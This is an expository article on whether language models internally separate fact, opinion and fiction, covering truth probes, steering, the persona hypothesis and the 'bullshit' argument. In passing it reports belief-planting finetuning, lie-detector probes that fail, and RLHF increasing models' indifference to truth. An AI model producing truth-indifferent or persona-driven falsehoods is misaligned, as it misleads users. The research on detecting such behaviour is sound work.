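# Whether language models internally distinguish fact from opinion and fiction

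## The claim that all training text is alike to a model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers make a model by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on an enormous body of text. That text includes encyclopedias, scientific papers and court records, as well as novels, jokes, opinion columns, advertisements and lies.

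Many commentators argue that a language model cannot distinguish fact from opinion and fiction, because it receives a physics textbook and a fantasy novel in the same form and learns from both by the same procedure. These premises are largely right, but whether the conclusion follows is an empirical question. Researchers have studied it by examining the internal activity of trained models, changing the text the models are given, and training models on documents whose status is known.

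Fiction has made up a good deal of the text used to train language models from the start. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, write that OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of some seven thousand novels, and that Google trained BERT on the same novels plus the English Wikipedia. They also cite Alex Reisner's count in *The Atlantic*, which found that roughly a third of the about 170,000 books Meta used for its LLaMA model were fiction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, list false statements, opinions, jokes and creative writing among the contents of a typical training set, and note that nobody fact-checks the data consistently.

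### Predicting the next token

Language modelling is older than neural networks and goes back at least to 1948, when Claude Shannon related the complexity of a message to how easily its next character or word can be predicted. For decades, as Roland and So explain, a language model was essentially a table of counts. To estimate how likely "me" is to follow "Call", researchers counted how often the pair occurred in a collection of text. Such a table is little help with sequences that never occurred in the collection. A neural network learns rules that also cover new sequences, and it can use very long stretches of preceding text, whereas the older models typically used two words.

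Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through the model's layers, a series of processing steps. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. For the text "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

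Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats one operation across the whole body of text. The model predicts the next token of a real passage, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token which actually came next would receive a higher probability another time. The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the next-token loss. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, it is

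L(θ) = − Σₜ log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ after everything before it. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the term comes to about 0.11. If it gave only 0.01, the term is about 4.6.

The training loss depends only on the tokens and the probabilities the model gives them. If an atlas contains "Paris is the capital of France" and a detective story contains "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street", a model that gives "France" and "Street" a probability of 0.9 each incurs the same loss on both. Training on a web page that says "Paris is the capital of Spain" raises the probability of "Spain" in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretraining attaches no "true/false" labels to statements, and that the model receives only examples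 of fluent language, from which it must approximate the overall distribution. Statements do differ in how often they appear, so Wachter and colleagues describe the result as a consensus view of truth and call the models "incidental truth tellers".

Removing errors from the training text would not make truth part of the training objective. The technical paper behind OpenAI's post, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, shows that minimising the pretraining loss would produce a model that generates errors even if the training text contained none. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, and a model that has not memorised a birthday can only produce a plausible date.

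After pretraining, developers also finetune chatbots, which means training the same model further on a smaller set of texts or with a different goal. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that raters can reward truthfulness, so a finetuned model may have received a signal about truth that a merely pretrained one never gets. Wachter and colleagues, however, think human feedback improves rhetoric more than truth and works best on simple prompts and easily verified facts.

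### Three claims under one slogan

Vint Cerf, a vice president at Google, was an early and prominent proponent of the sceptical view. In February 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he had compared ChatGPT to a salad shooter, which mixes facts together "because it doesn't know any better". In *Large Language Models*, a magazine column, he observed that many words found online are fiction and added, "All of this is absorbed into models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes more bluntly in *Humans versus machines* that language models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood".

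The best-known philosophical version is Hicks, Humphries and Slater's 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They borrowed the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter is someone indifferent to whether a statement is true. In a popular version for Scientific American, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they describe how a model predicts tokens and infer from this that there is little reason to connect its outputs to "any kind of internal representation at all".

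Herrmann and Levinstein reject that inference because how a trained system works can differ from what its training aimed at. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains some of the time, because doing so helped. Herrmann and Levinstein write that "it should be a live hypothesis" that language models do the same. Their argument establishes only that this is possible. It does not settle whether telling fact from fiction helps a model predict text.

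These writers are not all talking about the same thing, and much of the disagreement clears up once three claims come apart.

The claim about the training objective is that it contains no term for truth, fiction or opinion. One can check this by reading the loss function and the training procedure for evidence against it, such as truth labels on the pretraining text or a reward for truthful answers. The claim is correct for ordinary pretraining. If raters later rewarded a chatbot for truthfulness, the claim is correct only for its pretraining.

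The representation claim is that a finished model has no internal distinction between fact, opinion and fiction. Marcus asserts something close to this, as do Hicks and colleagues. The tutorial *Language Models* (2023) does too, stating that the nearest a model comes to encoding a fact is its record of which words tend to follow which. The claim would be hard to defend if researchers found a signal inside a model that separates factual from fictional content, including content they had not used to find the signal, and if altering the signal altered the model's output.

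Behaviour is also evidence for the representation claim, though it is less conclusive. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked a model whether various named things were real. For every fictional name, the researchers included a real counterpart from the same category, so that an invented mineral had an actual mineral beside it and the model could not rely on topic to tell them apart. On a measure where 1 is perfect separation, the model scored 0.992 for names that already occur in fiction, such as Hogwarts, and 0.938 for names made up for an experiment. Memorising which names come from stories could explain the first score, but it is a less plausible explanation of the second because the model had presumably never seen the made-up names. The model may still have judged those names fictional merely because they were unfamiliar.

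The learning claim is that a model trained on new documents absorbs what they say regardless of their status as fact, opinion or fiction, even if it can recognise that status. Cerf's remark about absorption falls under this claim. Training a model on documents plainly marked as false or fictional would refute the claim if the model did not afterwards treat their content as fact.

A model could distinguish fact from fiction internally and still fail to apply that distinction while learning. Similarly, a reader may know that a book is a historical novel and still come away believing its version of how a king died. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives a hint of something similar in models. It tested 25 models, each trained by synthetic document finetuning, on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen false claim as true. Their average score fell from 0.938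 to 0.620 for invented entities, but only from 0.992 to 0.925 for known fiction. The documents confidently presented their inventions as fact, so the result does not settle what happens when a document carries a warning.

"Absorb" is also vague, because a model can evidently repeat a claim far more readily than it acts on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false answers to factual questions. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a game where the right move depended on the same facts, they made wrong moves only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true answers. An experiment that measures only repetition will therefore make the learning claim look stronger than it is.

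### Four contrasts that cross

The phrase "fact and fiction" covers several distinctions. A statement is true or false depending on whether it matches the world. The person or thing it is about is real or fictional. The statement is one of fact or opinion depending on whether evidence could settle it. The event it describes is possible or impossible depending on whether it could happen. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides this last distinction into four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense.

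| Sentence | True of the world? | About something real? | Kind of statement | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Factual | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain. | No | Yes | Factual | Yes |
| Paris is the loveliest city in Europe. | No settled answer | Yes | Opinion | Not at issue |
| Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. | No, but true in the stories | No | Factual | Yes |
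| Harry Potter rode a flying broomstick. | No, but true in the stories | No | Factual | No |

Telling true statements from false ones is different from telling fact from fiction. The sentence "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" is true in the stories but false of the world, because Holmes never existed. A chatbot should answer "Baker Street" when asked for Holmes's address and "no" when asked whether he existed. To do both, a model has to keep track of what is true in the stories and of the fact that they are stories. An experimenter who finds that a model's internal state separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" still does not know on which side the Holmes sentence will fall.

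A sentence can also differ in status from the document that contains it. London lies on the Thames in the Holmes stories, as it does in reality, and an opinion column about a tax will usually contain some correct figures. Recognising the epistemic frame of a text, the stance a reader takes toward it as fact, fiction or someone's view, therefore helps in judging its sentences but does not establish whether each one is true.

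The contrast between what someone believes and what is true is easy to confuse with these. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun and colleagues, November 2025) concerns this contrast, although its title sounds like the representation claim. One of the failures it reports, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary, was that models corrected a user's false belief when they should have acknowledged that the user held it. If anything, such a correction suggests that the model had identified the belief as false.

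### Activations, probes and steering

Most direct tests of the representation claim look at activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes a text. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries and can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Herrmann and Levinstein ask the reader to imagine only two dimensions. A researcher can feed the model many true and many false statements, plot one point for each, and see whether the two groups lie apart. If they do, the direction from the false group to the true group is a truth direction.

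Lepori and colleagues used a simple method to find a direction in a model's activations. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether the event described is possible, recorded the activations at the final full stop of each, and subtracted one from the other. They then averaged these differences over many pairs to get the direction. To classify a new pair, they projected both sentences' activations onto the direction and checked which had the larger value. In open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, this sorted sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes far better.

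A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as its truth, from a model's activations alone. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks examples of one class above examples of the other. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly inverted. Because this work requires access to a model's internals, most published results come from open models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

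A successful probe may still mislead, because the probe is also trained and may have learned to solve the task on its own. *Language models wrestle with gaps in understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a way to check for this. A researcher named Jin used a probe to read which direction a simulated robot was facing from the activations of a model processing the robot's programs. Jin then changed the meanings of the commands to see whether the probe would adapt. It did not, which suggests that the model had been tracking the robot and the probe was only reading the result.

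In steering, the experimenter doesn't only read the activations but adds a chosen vector to them while the model runs, then checks whether its behaviour changes. If pushing activations along a supposed truth direction makes the model call false statements true, the model was probably relying on something along that direction.

### When information amounts to representation

Something can contain information without representing it in any interesting sense. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife although the snow does not represent animals. A dictionary is another. Training text stored on a disk also contains plenty of information about which passages come from novels, and a good enough classifier could extract it. So finding such information in a model's activations with a probe does not by itself show that the model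 represents, in that sense, the difference between fiction and other text.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding when an internal state deserves comparison with a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The test questions must be settled, and on such questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A probe may detect one of those properties instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that scored over 80 percent on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

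Coherence means that the readings follow the rules of logic. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, its negation should read as false, and rewording a sentence should not change its reading. A researcher can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but in a coherent set of readings "even" and "odd" cannot both be likely. However, too many things satisfy this criterion. "True in some other possible world" is as coherent as "true", and a consistent body of fiction would also pass.

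Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's internal state work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model could track truth with a separate mechanism for each subject and still, in a sense, have beliefs, but nobody could then read its state on a subject they had not already studied.

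Use is the hardest to establish, because it requires that the model draw on the state when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to carry an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple in the rain, and the model answers "umbrella". If the experimenter then pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and the model recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. In practice, experimenters can't expect one particular change in behaviour, because a system that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs than with false ones.

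Hofweber and colleagues use a stricter definition of "belief". A false belief is defective, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. They argue that the states of a merely pretrained model are defective only when they predict text badly, so even an accurate internal picture of the world would not consist of beliefs. Finetuning for truthfulness could change that. One can accept this argument and still reject the representation claim, which is about whether a distinction exists inside the model, not whether "belief" is the right name for it.

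The criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein wrote with truth in mind also apply fairly easily to fiction. A signal for fictional content should mark Hogwarts as fictional and Oxford as real. It should survive rewording, hold for myths and invented companies as well as novels, and affect the model's answer when someone asks whether a thing exists. The criteria are harder to apply to opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from their tests because there is no agreed answer to score a probe against. An experimenter can still test whether activations separate opinions from factual statements, but has to rely on someone's judgement of which sentences are opinions, and people do not always agree about that.

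## Why predicting text could teach the distinction

The pretraining loss has no term for truth or genre, but a model that doesn't distinguish genres will predict text less accurately. After the words "The dragon", a fantasy novel, a guide to Komodo Island and a report on Chinese New Year tend to continue differently. A model that infers from the earlier text which of these it is processing can give the right words a higher probability, which lowers its loss. Training may therefore produce an internal distinction between kinds of text.

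### A worked example

Suppose a body of text contains equal numbers of reliable and unreliable documents. Each claim in them can end in only two ways, one true and one false. The true ending appears 95 percent of the time in reliable documents and 20 percent of the time in unreliable ones. If we measure loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms, predicting a fair coin toss has a loss of one bit.

A model that cannot tell the documents apart does best by predicting the overall frequency of true endings, which is 57.5 percent. Its average loss is

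− 0.575 log₂ 0.575 − 0.425 log₂ 0.425 ≈ 0.98 bits per claim

so it does hardly better than someone guessing coin tosses. A model that can tell them apart predicts 95 percent in one kind of document and 20 percent in the other. It pays about 0.29 bits per claim in reliable documents and 0.72 in unreliable ones, or 0.50 on average. Telling the documents apart roughly halves the loss.

This works even if the documents have no labels. Sometimes the style of the first line shows whether a document is reliable. If it does not, the claims themselves are evidence. After one true ending, the probability that the document is reliable rises from 50 to 83 percent, and after one false ending it drops to 6 percent. Using only this evidence lowers a model's loss on the second claim to about 0.73 bits, which is already half of the possible reduction. But the model can use the evidence only if it has learned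 which ending is true, or at least which ending is more common in reliable documents.

### A small model that learns to detect false statements

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a model simple enough to follow this process in detail. They start from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

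They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1 percent of the events were marked as certain not to have happened. If those events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have that label about 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09 percent. This is weak support, because the labels record how an article presents an event, not whether the article is accurate. For example, an accurate report that two leaders did not meet contains an event marked as not having happened, but no false statement.

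Because truth correlates with style and topic in natural text, Ravfogel and colleagues trained their model on artificial data without those clues. Each example consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise a program draws both at random. A model that knows the capital of France can therefore tell from the first attribute whether to expect a correct second one.

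The size of the saving follows from a short calculation. Let A be the number of possible attributes, and suppose that it is large. A model that knows whether it is reading a true example loses nothing on the true ones and log A on the random ones, which averages (1 − ρ) log A. A model that doesn't know gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss is

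− ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/A) = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A

where H(ρ) is the binary entropy of ρ, the average loss when predicting a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. The two losses differ by exactly H(ρ). That comes to 1 bit if half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

The model has a single layer, in which attention combines information from the earlier tokens. A standard step called normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length. In the simplest version, "capital of France" adds a component for "Paris" and subtracts one for "capital of France", while "Paris" does the opposite. When the two occur together, their contributions cancel and leave a short vector. If "Rome" follows "capital of France", they don't cancel, and the vector is longer. Normalisation shrinks long vectors more than short ones, so the part that predicts the second attribute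 is weaker after a false statement. This makes the model less confident in the answer it has memorised, which matches the training data. The same rescaling creates a truth direction, and the researchers proved that without normalisation their simplified model cannot have a truth direction at the first attribute.

Learning took place in two phases. In a version with 512 subjects and 99 percent true examples, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data and then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false statement. A probe could not separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when the separation appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after false statements. This order makes sense, because the model has no basis for treating "Rome"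 as wrong until it has learned "Paris". The separation still emerged when only one example in a thousand was false, though it took longer. It did not emerge in this version when every example was true.

Networks of two to nine layers went through the same phases when trained on short English sentences, although the researchers still paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. They then tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta trained on ordinary text. When completing a sentence about which language someone speaks, the model gave the correct ending about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences of the same kind than after true ones. When the researchers steered its activations from the false group toward the true group, the probability of the correct ending tended to rise again, even after false sentences. The truth direction therefore seems to have contributed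 to the drop, which might otherwise be explained by the model imitating the preceding pattern.

To see when such a signal appears, they also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, saved at different points in its pretraining. They measured how many facts it could complete, how much more uncertain its predictions were after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart.

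| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

In Pythia, memorisation and the truth signal grew together for much of training, perhaps because a model in ordinary pretraining keeps encountering new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates Pythia's signal, which builds up gradually over many layers. Their small model shows that next-token prediction can produce a truth signal without labels or stylistic clues if false statements tend to occur together in the training data. How large models acquire theirs is still unknown.

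### Modelling the author

Real text contains many clues that the artificial data lacked, such as vocabulary, tone and the name of the publication. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models use these clues to infer what kind of author is writing. Their persona hypothesis treats the training text as the work of many agents, such as the BBC and the conspiracy site InfoWars, each with its own beliefs and style. No agent is right about everything, so a model cannot learn what is true by copying just one. But agents who are usually right may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on particular facts, and a model can group them into a "truthful persona". The model can then predict that an author who is right about vaccines will also be right about the climate.

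They first tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Before Alpaca began answering, a probe on its activations could predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65 percent, better than guessing but far from reliable. Joshi and colleagues think the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, from which the model had inferred a persona. Alternatively, Alpaca's activations may already have represented its answer by the end of the question, and the probe could have been responding to that.

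They also finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 percent of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent, although the facts in the training questions did not help with the test questions. Finetuning on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10 percent, and finetuning on ordinary trivia did not improve it. Truthful finetuning had evidently changed something general, which the researchers take to be the model's persona. They acknowledge a shallower explanation, which is that the model may just have learned to answer "no", since many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false premise. On a second collection of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while untruthful finetuning lowered it to 31 percent.

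Their strongest evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on invented arithmetic. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. In the other, the main agents were each right about some operators and wrong about others, so there was no reliable group, although the true answers still occurred. The experimenters then tested the model on pairings of agent and operator that did not appear in the training data. When the data contained a reliable group, the model predicted that an agent with a good record would be right again. When it contained no such group, the model predicted that the agent with the best record would be wrong, because the most similar agent had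 been wrong about that operator.

In the model trained on data that contained a reliable group, probes could also recover both the true and the false answer before the model wrote either, no matter which agent the equation named. The network seems to have computed both answers and then chosen the one that fit the agent. If large models work this way, they can write as a conspiracy theorist and still retain the correct answer. But these were four-layer networks that received the author's name as a token, whereas a large model usually has to infer the author from the text.

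Evidence from larger models only partly fits the hypothesis. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) that when a conversation casts one of Google's Gemma 3 models in a role, the model's factuality signal can reverse on the topic of that conversation. An inferred persona could explain this reversal, but a separate, stable record of the truth could not. The hypothesis also suggests a signal that works across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have general truth directions, but also others that work only within one domain.

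### Predictable text and true text

The saving in the worked example does not depend on truth. If half the documents agreed with astrology 95 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent, a model would save the same 0.48 bits by distinguishing astrologers' documents from astronomers'. Training on prediction rewards a model for learning how each kind of document continues. Even in the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" attribute is simply the one that most often follows its subject.

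This objection is serious for truth but much weaker for fiction and opinion, since a model that predicts well by sorting novels from encyclopedias already distinguishes them internally. The theory doesn't settle whether the model sorts them as fiction and fact or merely by their usual features, such as dialogue and dragons. To find out, an experimenter would need texts such as fiction with the usual features of factual writing, like an encyclopedia entry about a country that doesn't exist.

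Probes can have the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on datasets in which true statements lacked the properties that usually accompany truth. Many of the probes tracked those properties instead of truth. Some tracked how likely a response was, and others tracked whether it followed the instructions.

A widely repeated falsehood is even harder to detect, because sources that look reliable repeat it too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether prediction favours the truth when format and frequency don't distinguish it from falsehood. The main experiment trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the combined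 probability of that solution and all possible errors. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a 50 percent share. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave it 59 percent. When the errors consistently followed a single wrong rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. Further models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and consistent errors. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the models gave the wrong solution the higher probability in 90 percent of pairs.

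Truth thus has a modest advantage over scattered mistakes, but none over most of the consistent errors that Krestnikov tried. The exception was one wrong rule of a different design, over which truth had a slight advantage. Popular misconceptions are more like the consistent errors, since many people make the same mistake in similar words. A large model might still identify a misconception because other documents debunk it or because it conflicts with better-documented facts. These mathematical corpora had no such documents, so they cannot show whether that happens.

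Pretraining also doesn't teach the difference steadily. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the open OLMo 3 models saved at many points in training. They showed each copy a list of obviously true and obviously false statements, labelled as such, and then asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model would do well if it had taken the labels to mean "true" and badly if it had taken them to mean "sounds true". As training went on, the models switched back and forth between these two interpretations, although their scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable.

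Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data determine which prevail. In their tests, larger models switched less but did not stop switching. The smooth rise in the Pythia table may therefore be partly due to its simple facts, for which what is true and what sounds true are usually the same.

### The argument from indifference

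Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept most of these findings. They grant that if people are right more often than chance, true sentences will be more likely than false ones, and a model that produces likely text may also be right more often than chance. But they argue that it would still be a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, because good bullshit often contains some truth.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to whether its text is true, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they reflect what its designers built it to do, which is to produce text that passes for human writing. The paper calls text produced with this indifference "soft bullshit" and reserves "hard bullshit" for cases in which the speaker also means to mislead the audience about what it is doing. The paper acknowledges that whether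 ChatGPT produces hard bullshit depends on contested views about minds and meaning.

The argument correctly describes what pretraining optimises, and the persona hypothesis strengthens it. A model that writes like the BBC in one context and like InfoWars in another shows no commitment to the truth in either. But an argument about a system's aims cannot establish what information the system contains. A speechwriter who cares only about applause will soon learn which claims the audience knows to be false, because those claims get no applause, and may end up well informed without ever caring about the truth. The speechwriter's knowledge would be poorest where the audience is itself mistaken, and Krestnikov's results suggest that models would have trouble there too.

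Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution left open whether tracking the truth helps a model predict text. The worked example shows that it can. This is a reason to expect trained models to track the truth, but researchers still need to examine those models to find out whether they do.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced an index of models' indifference to truth and a test of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. It found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made bullshit significantly worse. Later training could hardly have had that effect if next-token prediction alone had already made the models wholly indifferent to truth. The human raters seem to have rewarded something other than truthfulness.

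## Probes for true and false statements

If tracking truth helps a model predict text, its activations should differ between true and false statements that are otherwise alike. Researchers have looked for this difference by training probes on the activations of open models. On simple statements about cities or vocabulary, these probes separate true from false almost perfectly. But they may be detecting something that only correlates with truth, such as how familiar a pair of names is.

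### How researchers build a truth probe

Work on these probes begins with statements whose truth nobody disputes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took templates such as "The city of … is in …", "The Spanish word … means …" and "… is larger than …" and filled them with correct and incorrect entries. A fixed template gives the true and false statements the same grammar and topic, so a probe cannot use those features to separate them. Marks and Tegmark also chose facts that the models very likely knew, because otherwise a probe might fail only because the model did not know the fact.

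The experimenter also has to choose which token's activations to read, and at which layer. To choose the token, Marks and Tegmark gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacements at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt pushed the model toward "TRUE". The activations at the name probably encode the city, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer the model is about to give. That leaves the end of the statement as the likely place for a judgement of the whole sentence, so Marks and Tegmark read the activations at its full stop.

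The full stop is also the same in every statement, whereas the last word varies. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), classifiers applied to the last word had an average AUROC of 0.534 before the model's first layer, so they must have been using the words themselves. Classifiers applied to the full stop scored exactly 0.5 at that stage.

The simplest way to find a truth direction is the subtraction that Lepori and colleagues used for possible and impossible events, here applied to the averages of the true and false statements:

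θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

A statement with activations h then gets the score θ·h, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A high score counts as "true". Logistic regression instead gives each statement a probability of being true,

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, but they can yield different directions. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the overlap. This helps it to sort the training statements, but the tilted direction is no longer the one along which the model encodes truth. In their experiments, directions from the difference of means had more influence on the model's output.

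Because real activations have thousands of entries, some direction will nearly always separate a few hundred training statements, whatever their labels. Researchers therefore score a probe on statements it has not seen, preferably on a new topic. They may also train it on a control task, in which arbitrary labels replace the real ones. Vicidomini shuffled the labels of 45 pairs of well-known facts 200 times and repeated the procedure each time. The AUROC was 0.938 with the real labels and averaged 0.588 with the shuffled ones. The shuffled average was above the chance level of 0.5 because the procedure kept the best of 29 layers, and one usually scored well by luck.

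As another control, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers without the language model, using only short sequences of characters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements. The classifiers did little better than guessing on most of the sets, but they reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons because the wording predicts the answer. For example, a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe trained and tested on those comparisons therefore reveals little about the model.

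### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations had only two entries, and that a model produced the following values at the full stop of four statements.

| Statement | Label | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | (1.5, 2.5) | 13 |
| Rome is in Italy. | True | (0.5, 1.5) | 7 |
| Paris is in Spain. | False | (−0.5, −2.5) | −11 |
| Rome is in Egypt. | False | (−1.5, −1.5) | −9 |

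The true statements average (1, 2) and the false ones (−1, −2), so the difference of means is (2, 4). To score a statement, we multiply its first entry by 2 and its second by 4 and add the results. For "Paris is in France" this gives 3 + 10 = 13.

The point halfway between the two averages is (0, 0), which scores 0, so the probe classifies any statement that scores above 0 as true. If the new statement "Lima is in Peru" has activations (0.5, 1), it scores 5, so the probe classifies it as true. Every true statement in this example scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1.

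### The first probing studies

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without truth labels, because they wanted a method that could work even where people cannot supply the right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions. It writes out each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that exactly one version is true. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the word. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average of

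L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, after correcting for their bias toward one answer, and logistic regression trained on labeled data reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the probe on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The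 prompt didn't mislead most of the other models, so they couldn't be used for the same comparison.

The loss rewards consistency, which properties other than truth can also have. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about their coherence criterion. A probe that swaps "true" and "false" throughout does equally well on this loss, so the researchers scored the probe using whichever assignment of labels gave the higher accuracy. A more serious difficulty is that a probe could track what most people would answer instead of truth, since that also reverses between the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question.

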